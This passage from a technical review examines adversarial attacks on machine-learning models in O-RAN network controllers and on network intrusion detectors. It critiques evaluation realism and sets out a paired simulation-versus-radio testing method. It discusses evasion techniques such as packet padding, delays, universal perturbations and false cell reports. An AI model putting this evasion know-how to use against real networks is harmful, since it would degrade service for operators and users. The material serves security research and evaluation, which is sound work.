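Both control loops finish within the controller's one-second limit, but the attacker has much less time, because the perturbation has to reach the database after the controller stores a record and before the victim xApp reads it. Chiejina and colleagues timed five steps, from collecting the data to sending the decision, and these account for the whole 545.7 milliseconds. Their timings therefore do not show how long a record waits in the database.

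This race probably explains why, in the network test, the single-step fast gradient sign method reduced throughput slightly more than five-step projected gradient descent, which is usually the stronger attack. Chiejina and colleagues suggest that the five-step attack took longer to alter the latest record. In Sapavath and colleagues' simulation, projected gradient descent reduced capacity more, as expected.

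Gajjar and colleagues measured the problem directly. Their black-box attacker sees the victim's inputs and decisions, trains a surrogate model on them, and uses the surrogate to create perturbations that it writes into the victim's data. Their interference detector and testbed were similar to those of Chiejina and colleagues, and the two teams share members, so the later study is not a fully independent check.

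The fast gradient sign method took 1.4 seconds per spectrogram on MobileNet, a fairly small image-recognition network, so it missed 64.5% of spectrograms. On the larger DenseNet, it took 4 seconds and missed 87.5%. These figures imply that a new spectrogram arrived about every half second.

A universal perturbation avoids the delay because the attacker computes it in advance. The table shows the victim's accuracy at the largest perturbation size tested, when every spectrogram receives its perturbation in time.

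| Surrogate | Agreement with victim before attack | Victim's accuracy, perturbation for each input | Victim's accuracy, universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as victim | 98.9% | 1.7% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 22.1% | 37.3% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 38.2% | 59.8% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 25.8% | 76.4% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 47.2% | 72.0% |

Offline, perturbations computed for each input look much stronger. But with MobileNet, they would reach only 35.5% of the spectrograms in time. If the detector is right 98% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy would be

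0.645 × 98% + 0.355 × 38.2% ≈ 77%.

The universal perturbation would leave it at about 60%, so the attack that looks weaker offline would do more damage in the live loop.

The results of the network test match this calculation. Gajjar and colleagues used MobileNet as the surrogate for both attacks. The universal perturbation consistently kept the base station on a fixed modulation, which raised the block error rate and lowered throughput. The attack computed for each input had an erratic effect because the detector often received an unaltered spectrogram and made the right decision. The paper plots these effects but does not report average losses.

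The 1.4-second limit applies only to this software and hardware. A graphics processor or a smaller surrogate model would probably be much faster. Chiejina and colleagues' white-box attacker used the victim's own small model and did substantial damage in the live loop without a universal perturbation.

The black-box attack also weakens Chiejina and colleagues' earlier claim for defensive distillation, which trains a second copy of a model on the first copy's softened outputs. Distillation had restored their detectors' accuracy to 96% and 98.3%, but Gajjar and colleagues overcame it with only a slightly larger perturbation. They suggest that the surrogate copies the victim's decisions and still provides the gradients that distillation is supposed to hide.

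### Switching off cells

Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an rApp that saves power by switching off cells when demand is low. Each sector in their example has a coverage cell, which serves a wide area, and two smaller capacity cells that add throughput. The rApp reads the load on each cell and its neighbours, then chooses one of six actions, such as switching off both capacity cells.

The attack on the model used real measurements from a city's mobile network, taken every 15 minutes over 40 days. At the largest perturbation size, the universal perturbation from a MobileNet surrogate produced the attacker's chosen action 68.8% of the time and some wrong action 90.0% of the time. The figures for a DenseNet surrogate were only 32.4% and 63.8%, although it agreed with the victim on 99.4% of ordinary inputs, so a surrogate can evidently match a model's normal decisions closely and still be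 a poor guide to its weaknesses.

Time is less of a constraint here. Projected gradient descent took 29.75 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. An attacker could process about 250 inputs in each 15-minute interval, and more with several computers. Gajjar and colleagues consider this impractical for thousands of cells, but it would be enough for a small town.

A separate test used Keysight's RICtest, a commercial emulator of base stations and phones, to measure the attack's effect on users. The emulated network had three coverage cells and six capacity cells. When the attack switched off two capacity cells at peak time, their users moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which became overloaded, and total throughput fell sharply.

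The 68.8% success rate comes from real load data, but the loss of throughput comes from emulated users and traffic. The emulator test also shows the result of an attack that succeeded at the worst possible moment, so it doesn't give the average loss to users from attacks made at all hours with a 68.8% success rate.

### A cell that lies about itself

In *Rogue Cell* (2025), Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues consider an attacker who needs no access to the controller's database. Several companies may operate cells in a shared network and earn money for each user they serve. A dishonest company could send the controller false measurements to attract more users.

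The attack targets a group of xApps that move phones between cells. One xApp detects phones with unusually poor service, another predicts the quality each phone would get from neighbouring cells, and a third decides whether to move the phone. The attacker trains a substitute for the prediction model and searches for small changes to its own reports that raise the predicted quality.

Aizikovich and colleagues ran the O-RAN Software Community's real controller software on cloud servers and simulated the rest of the network, which had six cells and 50 moving phones, without radio hardware. The simulator sent measurements to the controller and carried out the handovers it ordered, so the attack could influence later measurements as it would in a real network.

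| Cell | Average users without attack | Average users with one dishonest cell |
|---|---|---|
| BS5, the attacker | 4.27 | 10.61 |
| BS6 | 14.34 | 8.21 |
| BS3 | 14.01 | 14.31 |
| BS1 | 8.14 | 8.81 |
| BS2 | 4.64 | 4.21 |
| BS4 | 4.59 | 3.83 |

The abstract gives the attacker's gain as 248.5%, but the cell averaged 10.61 users in the dishonest run and 4.27 in the honest one, an increase of 148.5%. The comparison also exaggerates how many users the cell attracted, because the cell lost users in the honest run. Both runs had the same starting conditions, and the cell never had more than seven users in the honest run or fewer than seven in the dishonest one, so it must have started with seven in both. Its average in the dishonest run was about 50% above that starting number.

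When BS1 also sent false reports, its average number of users rose from 8.97 to 13.83, and BS5's rose from 4.56 to 11.21. BS6 lost half of its users.

These figures show that the operator of BS6 lost business, but not that users got worse service. Aizikovich and colleagues expect the attack to reduce service quality, since phones end up on cells that aren't the best for them. However, BS6 was one of the two busiest cells and BS5 one of the quietest, so moving users from BS6 to BS5 could relieve congestion and partly make up for a weaker signal. Measuring each user's throughput before and after the handovers would show whether service got worse.

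Aizikovich and colleagues do not report how long the attack takes to compute, so it is uncertain whether a real cell could prepare its false reports in time. They also compare the attack only with honest reporting, although a cell that simply exaggerated its throughput might attract as many users without machine learning.

Their detector, MARRS, learns what honest reports look like and flags unusual ones. It identified the attack with 99.2% accuracy, but the researchers trained and tested it in the same simulated network. The attacker also made no attempt to avoid detection.

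### From wrong decisions to lost service

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, but the effect on users depends on what the network does next.

| Wrong decision | Network's response | Likely effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed signal classified as clean | Keeps a fast, fixed modulation | More failed blocks and lower throughput |
| Clean signal classified as jammed | Adapts the modulation to a good channel | Little or none |
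| Busy capacity cell switched off | Moves users to the coverage cell | Lower throughput |
| Empty capacity cell switched off | Has no users to move | None until demand returns |
| Idle capacity cell left on | Uses more electricity | None |

The 0% accuracy that Chiejina and colleagues report overstates the harm. Their dataset has equal numbers of clean and jammed spectrograms. If the test set has the same balance, hiding jamming alone could not reduce accuracy below about 50%. The remaining errors must then be false alarms, which would barely affect users in this network.

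An attack that rarely succeeds could still cause serious disruption if each error lasts a long time, especially if the attacker waits for peak hours. In the spectrogram loop, the xApp can correct a wrong decision about half a second later. If the power-saving rApp decides once every 15 minutes, as the interval of its data suggests, one wrong decision can keep a busy cell off for about 1,800 times as long.

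Errors can also spread to parts of the network that the attacker does not control. In *Rogue Cell*, one of the six cells sent false reports, and a neighbouring cell that sent no false reports lost 43% of its users. Measuring only the prediction model's error would not show this loss or which operator suffered it.

None of the four studies attacked an operator's live network. The power-saving attack on recorded city data came closest, but a recording cannot show how users and neighbouring cells would respond, and it leaves out the operator's safeguards. For example, a base station could reject commands to switch off any cell that is carrying heavy traffic. If it relied on its own load measurements rather than the altered records, the attack would not affect users at peak time, even if it fooled the rApp every time.

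## Synthetic and recorded traffic in attacks on intrusion detectors

In the O-RAN studies, attackers edited measurements in the controller's database or reported false ones. Someone trying to get past an intrusion detector usually controls only packets, but many researchers take public datasets of recorded traffic and alter the detector's input features directly. Their results apply to a working network only if real packets could produce the altered features and the dataset resembles that network's traffic.

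### From packets to flow features

Most detectors in this research classify flows, which are series of packets with the same addresses, ports and transport protocol. A program called a flow exporter groups the packets and computes features of each flow, such as its duration, packet count and total bytes. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, reports that some provide 10 to 15 of these features and others more than 100.

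Exporters also differ in when they end a flow. Most close it after a period without packets and split long connections at a fixed age, called the active timeout. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that CICFlowMeter, the exporter used to create the widely used dataset CIC-IDS2017, has no standard active timeout. A ten-minute connection could therefore be one row in the dataset but five rows on a network whose exporter splits flows every two minutes. An attack designed for the single row would have no equivalent on that network.

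### An impossible flow

Suppose a hijacked camera sends ten 600-byte packets, or 6,000 bytes in total. The detector is less likely to flag small packets, so an attack algorithm changes the mean packet size to 300 bytes and leaves the other features unchanged. No real traffic could have this combination of features, because ten packets with a mean size of 300 bytes add up to 3,000 bytes, not 6,000.

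The attacker could get close to the intended mean by splitting each packet in two. If every packet has a 40-byte header, the original ten carry 5,600 bytes of content. Twenty smaller packets carry the same content but need another 400 bytes of headers.

| Feature | Original traffic | Feature-space attack | Each packet split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total bytes | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,400 |
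| Mean packet size | 600 | 300 | 320 |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Can it exist? | Yes | No | Yes |

The split doubles the packet count, which could make the flow more suspicious and cancel the benefit of smaller packets. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features and include them in a general theory of attacks on real objects. The theory explains why success rates measured on features tend to be too high.

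Averaging genuine flows can produce an impossible one. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) attacks a detector by moving the features of each malicious flow towards the average benign flow. If one benign flow has a single 1,000-byte packet and another has nine 100-byte packets, their averages are 5 packets, 950 bytes and a mean packet size of 550 bytes. No real flow could have all three values, because five packets with a mean size of 550 bytes total 2,750 bytes. The study keeps some features fixed and limits the others to plausible values, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee a flow that an attacker could produce.

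### What a packet-level attack has to preserve

A packet-level attack avoids arithmetically inconsistent features because the exporter computes them from actual packets. But the packets still have to follow the protocol. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an acknowledgement sent before the data it acknowledges, which would violate the protocol.

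Attackers can also increase packet sizes and delays more easily than they can reduce them. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) note in *NetGuise* that a sender can safely pad or delay packets but cannot send them before they exist, and that shrinking their contents can change how the connection behaves. Most gradient attacks let a feature rise or fall by the same amount, so they allow decreases that padding and delay cannot produce.

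The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. An attacker who halves the rate of a flood to look normal also halves the load on the victim. *PLAA* (2026), which changes the flow features by changing the packets themselves, leaves out fast denial-of-service attacks because they do not need to evade detection. On CIC-IDS2017, it tests slow denial-of-service attacks and password guessing, which can often continue at a reduced pace.

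### How much the constraints matter

Ennaji and colleagues list 16 attack studies and criticise four for ignoring the links between features. In one of the four, the attack produced negative packet sizes. The researchers replaced these with zeros, but this did not make the rest of the row consistent.

They also criticise two studies for using outdated data. One of them introduced IDSGAN, which alters only features that an attack does not depend on, but tested it on NSL-KDD, a selection of records of traffic from the 1990s.

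*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often standard attacks break protocol rules. The researchers ran seven attack algorithms against a small neural network trained on NSL-KDD, then discarded altered flows with impossible combinations, such as a TCP flow with a service that only uses UDP. Depending on the algorithm, up to 80.3% of the altered flows were invalid. For most algorithms, discarding the invalid flows reduced the attack's severity by 52% to 99.8%.

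These reductions probably overstate the protection that the rules give. Grini and colleagues applied the filter after each attack had finished, so they measured how often algorithms that don't account for the rules happen to produce valid flows. An attacker who knew the rules could search only among valid flows and find more effective ones.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained two decision-tree detectors (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, but not the server's replies or the TCP flags. Depending on the attack and its budget, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke arithmetic rules, such as bytes per second equaling total bytes divided by duration. Instead of discarding these flows, Zaro repaired them by repeating the attacks and recomputing the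 dependent features after every step.

The table shows the share of malicious flows detected when the threshold is set so that about 1% of benign flows trigger an alarm. The designed attack repeatedly queries the detector and keeps changes that make the flow look less malicious.

| Detector | No attack | Random changes | Designed attack | Designed attack, arithmetic repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
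| Random forest | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.7% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 98.8% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

Repairing the arithmetic made no significant difference, so the attack on the neural networks did not depend on impossible values. These results use the largest budget, which Zaro treats as a stress test. It lets the attacker multiply or divide a typical feature by about five. At a more realistic budget, which allows roughly a doubling, all four detectors still caught more than 90% of malicious flows.

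The two studies therefore differ on how much realistic constraints weaken an attack. They also use different data and enforce different rules. Grini and colleagues' filter checks protocols, services and flags, while Zaro's repair enforces eight arithmetic rules. A flow can obey all eight even if no sequence of packets could produce it, so Zaro's result does not show that the attacks would work on a network.

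The choice of features that the attacker may change probably matters more than the arithmetic. The attack barely affected the tree-based detectors, and an exact search at the realistic budget confirmed that almost no evasions existed within the permitted changes. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that the trees rely heavily on replies and flags. A study that let the attacker change those features too might find the same detectors vulnerable.

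Real intruders may not use gradient-based algorithms. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients in a real intrusion. They think simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. Padding or delaying packets at random is therefore a realistic attack as well as a useful experimental control.

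### The same attack in features and in packets

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) compares an attack before and after its conversion into packets. It uses PANDA, an attack by Swain and colleagues that turns 235 packets into a black-and-white image, with one row per packet and one pixel per bit. PANDA changes only the 32 pixels in each row that encode the time since the previous packet. Because the image can be converted back into packets, the method is supposed to produce traffic that an attacker could send.

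The altered images clearly changed the detector's score, but when the researchers saved them as packet files and read the files back in, the score returned almost to that of the original malicious traffic. Bunzel and Siwakoti explain that saving the images partly undid the changes because packet files store times in whole microseconds and timestamps must move forward.

Another possible cause is the size of the perturbation. Each pixel starts as 0 or 1, and the attack adds or subtracts 0.5, then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Every changed pixel therefore ends up at 0.5. Bits in a packet can only be 0 or 1, so the conversion has to round these pixels, and any effect the 0.5 values had on the detector is lost.

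Bunzel and Siwakoti also propose two detectors as a defence. The first flags 99.7% of the altered images, but it reads images that have never been saved as packets, and a detector on a network would not receive such images. The second reads the saved packets and flags 98.6% of the altered traffic, but much of that traffic probably no longer evades the original intrusion detector, so catching it is less useful.

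Saving packets to a file is still easier than sending them. With live traffic, the attacker also has to alter each packet before seeing the next one. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this constraint using classifiers that identify an application from at most its first 30 packets. They aimed to evade censorship by making blocked traffic look like traffic from a particular permitted application. A proxy on the user's side and a relay beyond the censor padded and delayed the packets.

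| Dataset | NetGuise, all early packets known in advance | NetGuise, one packet at a time | Best competing method, one packet at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VANT | 82.0% | 33.2% | 15.5% |
| UTMobileNet | 81.8% | 5.6% | 4.1% |

In both NetGuise tests, the changes respected limits on packet size, bandwidth and delay, so the drop in success comes from not knowing the later packets. Testing only on complete recordings would have overstated success by a factor of about 2.5 on VANT and 15 on UTMobileNet, which contains mobile app traffic.

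An intruder would have less control than this evader, because nobody at the victim's end would pad the server's replies. But the intruder's goal is easier, since any benign-looking result is enough. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that predicts the features of a live flow and chooses a change for each outgoing packet. The attack evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time, so an attack can succeed without knowing the later packets.

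### Real, emulated and generated traffic

The traffic in the dataset matters as much as the way an attack changes it. Goldschmidt and Chudá distinguish three kinds.

| Kind of traffic | How it arises | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | People and devices use a working network | Genuine behaviour | Privacy; undetected attacks may be mixed in |
| Emulated | Scripts or tools send packets through a test network | Reliable labels | Simplified users and conditions |
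| Synthetic | A model writes packets or flow records without using a network | Cheap and flexible | Nothing guarantees that a network could produce it |

Most public datasets contain emulated traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite Catillo and colleagues, who found that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets fail to disrupt their target or assume an unrealistic set-up. If an evasion study starts from such an attack, the traffic it produces may be harmless even if it preserves every original packet.

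Synthetic and recorded traffic also differ in class balance. If one flow in a hundred is malicious, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows raises about as many false alarms as real ones. An operator may raise the alarm threshold to reduce the workload, which also makes evasion easier. The same attack would look harder in a test on balanced data with a lower threshold.

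Generated flow records can look convincing by standard measures. In *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification*, Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) trained 11 generators on flow records from four datasets. The best three scored between 98.9% and 99.9% on a measure that compares generated records with the original records on the distribution of each feature and the correlations between features.

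They then trained a random forest to tell generated records from original ones. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random generated record as more likely to be generated than a random original one, was about 64% for the best three generators. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated records still differed detectably from the originals. A high correlation score also does not ensure that a record's total bytes equal its packet count multiplied by its mean packet size. If a detector learned to recognise such inconsistencies, a researcher could mistake flaws in the generator for signs of an attack.

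Some researchers also use altered versions of known attacks to represent attacks that nobody has seen yet. Zaro tested this substitution by removing one family of attacks, such as port scans or password guessing, from the training data at a time. The transformer detected 94.6% of altered known attacks in the worst case at the realistic budget, but only 22.8% of flows from unseen families. The random forest detected 99.7% and 76.2%, respectively. A known attack with small changes stays close to the training examples, which a new attack may not resemble at all.

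### When normal traffic is too regular

A simple traffic generator might send packets independently at a constant average rate. At 100 packets a second, it sends about 10,000 packets in 100 seconds, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. People load a page, read it and then load another, so their traffic comes in bursts and the packet count varies much more.

Synthetic traffic that is too regular can make evasion look harder than it is. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the packet count exceeds 99% of normal values. With the simple generator, the threshold is about 10,230 packets. If the standard deviation on a real network were 3,000, the threshold would be about 17,000. An attacker who added 1,000 packets to the average count would exceed the first threshold but stay well below the second.

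Synthetic traffic can also make evasion look easier. If every benign camera sends one 600-byte packet a second, an attacker can copy that profile exactly. A detector trained on a few fixed applications may also learn to recognise attacks by a single feature, such as the constant packet size of one attack tool. Padding the packets would then defeat the detector, whereas more varied training data might have forced it to use other signs of the attack.

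In Zaro, two detectors trained only on benign flows caught an average of 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both usually ranked attacks above most benign flows, but not above the strangest 1%. Zaro attributes this to the many odd but harmless flows in the data. A dataset without those flows would make such detectors look much better and evasion look harder.

This happened even with emulated traffic. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that the CIC-IDS2017 dataset simulates 25 users over five days. A working network with thousands of users would probably contain more unusual flows. No study described here varies the regularity of normal traffic while keeping the attack the same, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

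### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

CIC-IDS2017 also has errors unrelated to its simulated users. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* summarises audits by Engelen and colleagues, among others. They found wrong labels, and they found that the flow exporter, CICFlowMeter, ended some TCP connections incorrectly, duplicated and miscalculated features, and misidentified protocols. If the exporter splits a connection in the wrong place, the resulting row describes a flow that never existed as recorded, and a feature-space attack on that row alters an incorrect record.

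According to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025), the raw packet captures do not contain the exporter's errors, so researchers can recompute the flows with a corrected tool. The paper also notes that the dataset's creators implemented one of the denial-of-service attacks, DoS Hulk, incorrectly. Recomputing the flows cannot fix this, because the faulty attack is in the packets.

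The corrected version still needs cleaning. Zaro removed 384,774 of the dataset's 2.1 million flows, all but 28 of them exact duplicates. If copies of a flow appear in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by memorising it. Zaro also cites Lanvin and colleagues, who found that errors in the dataset substantially changed the reported performance of detectors.

Even without duplicates, a random split puts similar flows from the same attack session in both the training and test sets. Zaro repeated the tests, training on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and testing on the rest. The convolutional network's detection rate without an attack fell from 99.9% to 96.2%. Its worst result at the realistic budget fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, so the random split had overstated its robustness by about ten points. The random forest lost only about one point.

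Results from different studies are also hard to compare. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers use different versions of the dataset's 15 classes, and some leave out classes. An attack could therefore appear stronger in one study only because its test included more traffic that is easy to disguise.

### Traffic from a 5G network

Few public datasets come from mobile networks, partly because operators are reluctant to share their customers' traffic. Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2022) collected *5G-NIDD* on a 5G test network at the University of Oulu in Finland. Real phones produced the benign traffic. Raspberry Pi computers connected through 5G modems used open-source tools to attack a server at the edge of the network. The dataset covers nine types of intrusion.

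The attacks are emulated in Goldschmidt and Chudá's terms, but they crossed a physical 5G network. This matters for attacks that change timing, because a 5G modem often has to wait for the base station to assign it time to transmit, which alters the gaps between packets before they reach a detector. Timing changes as small as the microseconds lost in Bunzel and Siwakoti's packet files would probably not survive transmission. Padding should be less affected, because the radio link delivers each packet at the size it was sent.

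Researchers can use 5G-NIDD to test evasion on traffic with realistic 5G delays, but the recordings do not include the network's response to altered packets. Padding increases the load on the cell, which could lengthen delays for the attacker and everyone else. To account for this effect, a researcher would have to rerun the attack on the test network with the altered packets and recompute the features from a new capture.

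Mobile operators also forecast traffic, for example to plan when a cell can be switched off. A forecaster typically reads the total load on each cell, so an attacker who can edit the records can raise or lower its inputs. An attacker with only a few phones can add traffic but can't remove other people's, so they can only raise the load. A phone uploading at 20 megabits per second adds 2.25 gigabytes in 15 minutes, so two phones could raise the load by 10% on a cell that normally carries 45 gigabytes in that time.

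A feature-space test that allows changes of 10% in either direction would therefore let this attacker make decreases that the phones cannot produce. Even the increase is possible only if the cell has spare capacity. In a full cell, the extra uploads would displace other users' traffic, which would worsen their service but hardly change the total.

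## How to test whether an attack result holds on a live network

An evaluator can measure the gap between simulation and reality with a paired test, which runs the same attack on the same model in simulation and on real equipment, so that only the setting changes.

The steps below use an invented example. A monitoring receiver uses a neural network to recognise the modulation of each frame, a short block of received samples. An attacker with a separate radio transmits a universal perturbation to make the network misidentify the modulation. The evaluator has simulated this attack and wants to know how much of its effect would remain over a real radio link.

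### The attacker and the measure

The evaluator starts by specifying what the attacker can observe, change and know. For a radio attack, this includes the model's parameters, the current signal, the attacker's channel and the victim's timing. For an attack on an xApp, it includes the records the attacker can read and write. If a testbed lacks the access controls that the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) requires, the evaluator should install them or state that the test assumes the attacker has already bypassed them.

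The test also has to define a specific goal for the attacker. *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, distinguishes making a model give incorrect results from degrading its general performance. An intruder who wants one stolen sensor accepted needs a particular wrong label, so overall accuracy would be a poor measure of that attack.

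For the monitoring receiver, accuracy is suitable. The evaluator calculates two quantities from it:

attack-specific effect = accuracy under the noise control − accuracy under attack

retained share = real effect ÷ simulated effect

In the simulation, the model is right 88% of the time under random noise and 40% of the time under attack, so the attack's effect is 48 percentage points. Comparing against accuracy under noise, rather than on clean signals, excludes the damage that any equally strong signal would do.

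Accuracy can hide a large change in how well a model detects a rare class. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained and tested Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, on two datasets. Both had ten harmless apps from Google Play for every malicious one. When the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores, Drebin detected 96.4% of them. When they also came from Google Play, it detected 84.6%, yet accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. A jamming detector on a network that is rarely jammed could likewise miss most of the jamming and still have high accuracy.

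### A written prediction

Before transmitting anything, the evaluator writes down what the simulation implies for the radio test and what result would contradict it. In the example, the evaluator predicts that the effect, averaged over 12 places, will be at least 24 points, half of the simulated 48. Without a prediction, an evaluator who measured 18 points could choose to present this as proof that the attack works by radio or as proof that the simulated effect was too large.

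A prediction must be precise enough for a result to contradict it. Patel registered predictions before each main experiment. One was that 50 measurements from a site would identify a standard channel profile that closed at least half of the gap to an estimator trained on that site. The prediction did not specify whether to measure the gap across the whole antenna array or for each antenna separately. In a laboratory room, the chosen profile closed 49% of the gap by one measure and about 90% by the other, so whether the prediction held depended on the measure.

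### Matching the two settings

Both tests need the same trained model, the same software for preparing its input and the same perturbation. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) notes that a model that keeps learning can respond differently to the same input at different times. The evaluator should therefore freeze one version of the model and use it in both tests.

The SNR of the victim's signal and the power of the perturbation also have to match at the receiver. The evaluator can measure them by turning on the transmitters one at a time, with the receiver's automatic amplification switched off. With both transmitters off, the receiver picks up only noise. If turning on the attacker's radio raises the reading by 3 dB, the total power has doubled, so the perturbation is as strong as the noise (a PNR of 0 dB). The automatic amplification is part of the victim, so the evaluator switches it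 back on for the attack.

Matching the received power keeps distance from affecting the comparison. If the attack then has a smaller effect over the air, the cause must be something other than a weaker perturbation, such as a change in its phase or timing. The evaluator can then use the measured path loss to calculate separately how close an attacker would have to be or how much power they would have to transmit.

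For attacks on traffic classifiers and xApps, the evaluator matches the permitted changes instead of the power. If the simulated attacker can pad packets by up to 200 bytes and delay them by up to 10 milliseconds, the attacker on the live network gets the same limits. Random padding and delays within those limits replace the noise control. For an O-RAN database, replaying an old record is another useful control.

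### Clean, noise and shuffled controls

At each place, the evaluator sends four kinds of frame: clean, with random noise added, with the perturbation's values added in shuffled order, and with the perturbation itself. Sandler and colleagues used both the noise and the shuffled control. The four kinds should alternate in random order within a few seconds. If all the clean frames were sent in the morning and all the attacked ones in the afternoon, the effect of a door opened in between could be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

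The noise should have the same average power and bandwidth as the perturbation, measured after the receiver's filter. Each frame needs fresh noise, since one random sequence may be unusually harmful or harmless.

Shuffling spreads the perturbation's power across frequencies. If the original perturbation occupied a narrow band, the receiver's filter may remove much of the shuffled version, which would make the control too weak and the attack's design look more important than it was. The evaluator can then add another control that keeps the strength of each frequency component and randomises only its phase.

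If the shuffled values do as much damage as the original perturbation, the order of the values does not matter, even if Gaussian noise is harmless. If the victim model's accuracy on clean frames is much lower by radio than in simulation, the model has trouble with real signals in general.

### Adding real conditions one at a time

A single comparison between an idealised simulation and a radio link can show that the attack's effect shrank, but not why. To look for the cause, the evaluator can add path loss, random phase, echoes, timing errors and frequency offsets to the simulation separately. The evaluator can also change the equipment in steps, starting with a cable and a shared clock, then using separate clocks, and then replacing the cable with antennas.

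The order in which the evaluator adds these effects can change the explanation. In the example, random phase and frequency offset give these simulated results:

| Conditions in the simulation | Attack-specific effect |
|---|---|
| Neither | 48 points |
| Random phase | 24 points |
| Frequency offset | 23 points |
| Both | 20 points |

If the evaluator adds random phase first, it appears to weaken the attack by 24 points and the frequency offset by only 4. In the opposite order, the offset weakens it by 25 points and random phase by only 3. Either one alone ruins most of the perturbation, so adding the other has little further effect.

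A good compromise is to test each condition alone, then remove each one in turn from the complete set. For five conditions, this takes 12 simulations, including one with no conditions and one with all five, while testing every combination would take 32. Liu and colleagues studied RAFA by removing the attack's protections rather than the conditions it faced.

### New places, days and devices

The evaluator will probably need a few places to set up the radios and correct mistakes. Results from those places should not count towards the final result, because the evaluator has already adjusted the test to them. Arp and colleagues use the term "data snooping" for the use of information that would not be available in practice. They found it at least partly present in 73% of 30 papers from leading security conferences. More than half of the papers also had problems with laboratory-only evaluation.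 Most of the papers concern detectors of malware, intrusions and similar threats, so these shares may differ for wireless attacks.

As with recorded data, the final test should hold out whole places, days and devices. The evaluator also has to vary them independently. If the evaluator uses one receiver at six places on Monday and another at six other places on Tuesday, a difference in results could come from the places, the day or the receiver. Using both receivers at every place on both days would separate these causes.

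A model may also depend on something the evaluator has not thought of. In the Android experiment, the web address of Google Play was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. Arp and colleagues recommend software that identifies which parts of the input influenced a model's output. For the monitoring receiver, such software might show that its model relies on interference found in only one building.

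### The radio result

By radio, the example network is right 80% of the time under the noise control and 62% of the time under attack.

| Setting | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy under attack | Attack-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| Radio | 80% | 62% | 18 points |

The attack retained 18 of the 48 points of its effect, or 37.5%. The 30-point drop came from accuracy being 22 points higher under attack and 8 points lower under noise. The simulation with random phase and a frequency offset had an effect of 20 points, so those two conditions could explain most of the drop.

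The 8 points matter because a model that makes more mistakes under noise has less accuracy for the attack to remove. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing each effect by the accuracy under noise. The attack removes 55% of the correct answers in simulation and 22.5% by radio, so the corrected retained share is about 41%. This is close to the uncorrected share, but the two could differ a lot if the model were much less accurate by radio.

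The retained share, which is the attack's effect over the radio divided by its effect in simulation, is unreliable when the simulated effect is small. If an attack reduces accuracy by 2 points in simulation, a 1-point error in the radio result changes the share by 50 percentage points. The share is also less informative when the attack reduces accuracy to zero in both settings. If accuracy under noise is also the same in both, the share is 100%, even if a perturbation ten times weaker would have been enough in simulation. Testing several power levels avoids this second problem, because the evaluator can compare how much power the attack needs in each setting for the same effect.

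### Counting places, not frames

The evaluator tested 12 places and sent 1,000 frames per condition at each, or 12,000 per condition in total. If every frame were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would be

18 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.80 × 0.20/12,000 + 0.62 × 0.38/12,000) ≈ 18 ± 1.1 points.

This is misleadingly narrow. All the frames at one place share the same walls, antenna positions and typical echoes, so 1,000 of them give little information about what would happen elsewhere. The evaluator should instead calculate the effect at each place and treat the 12 results as the data. If their standard deviation is 12 points, the interval is

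18 ± 2.20 × 12/√12 ≈ 18 ± 7.6 points.

The factor 2.20 comes from the t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from only 12 values. The interval runs from 10.4 to 25.6 points. If the simulation used so many random channels that its uncertainty is negligible, the retained share is between about 22% and 53%.

The data are not enough to determine whether at least half of the effect remains, because the interval based on places includes the written prediction of 24 points. Only the narrow interval, which ends at 19.1 points, seems to rule out that prediction.

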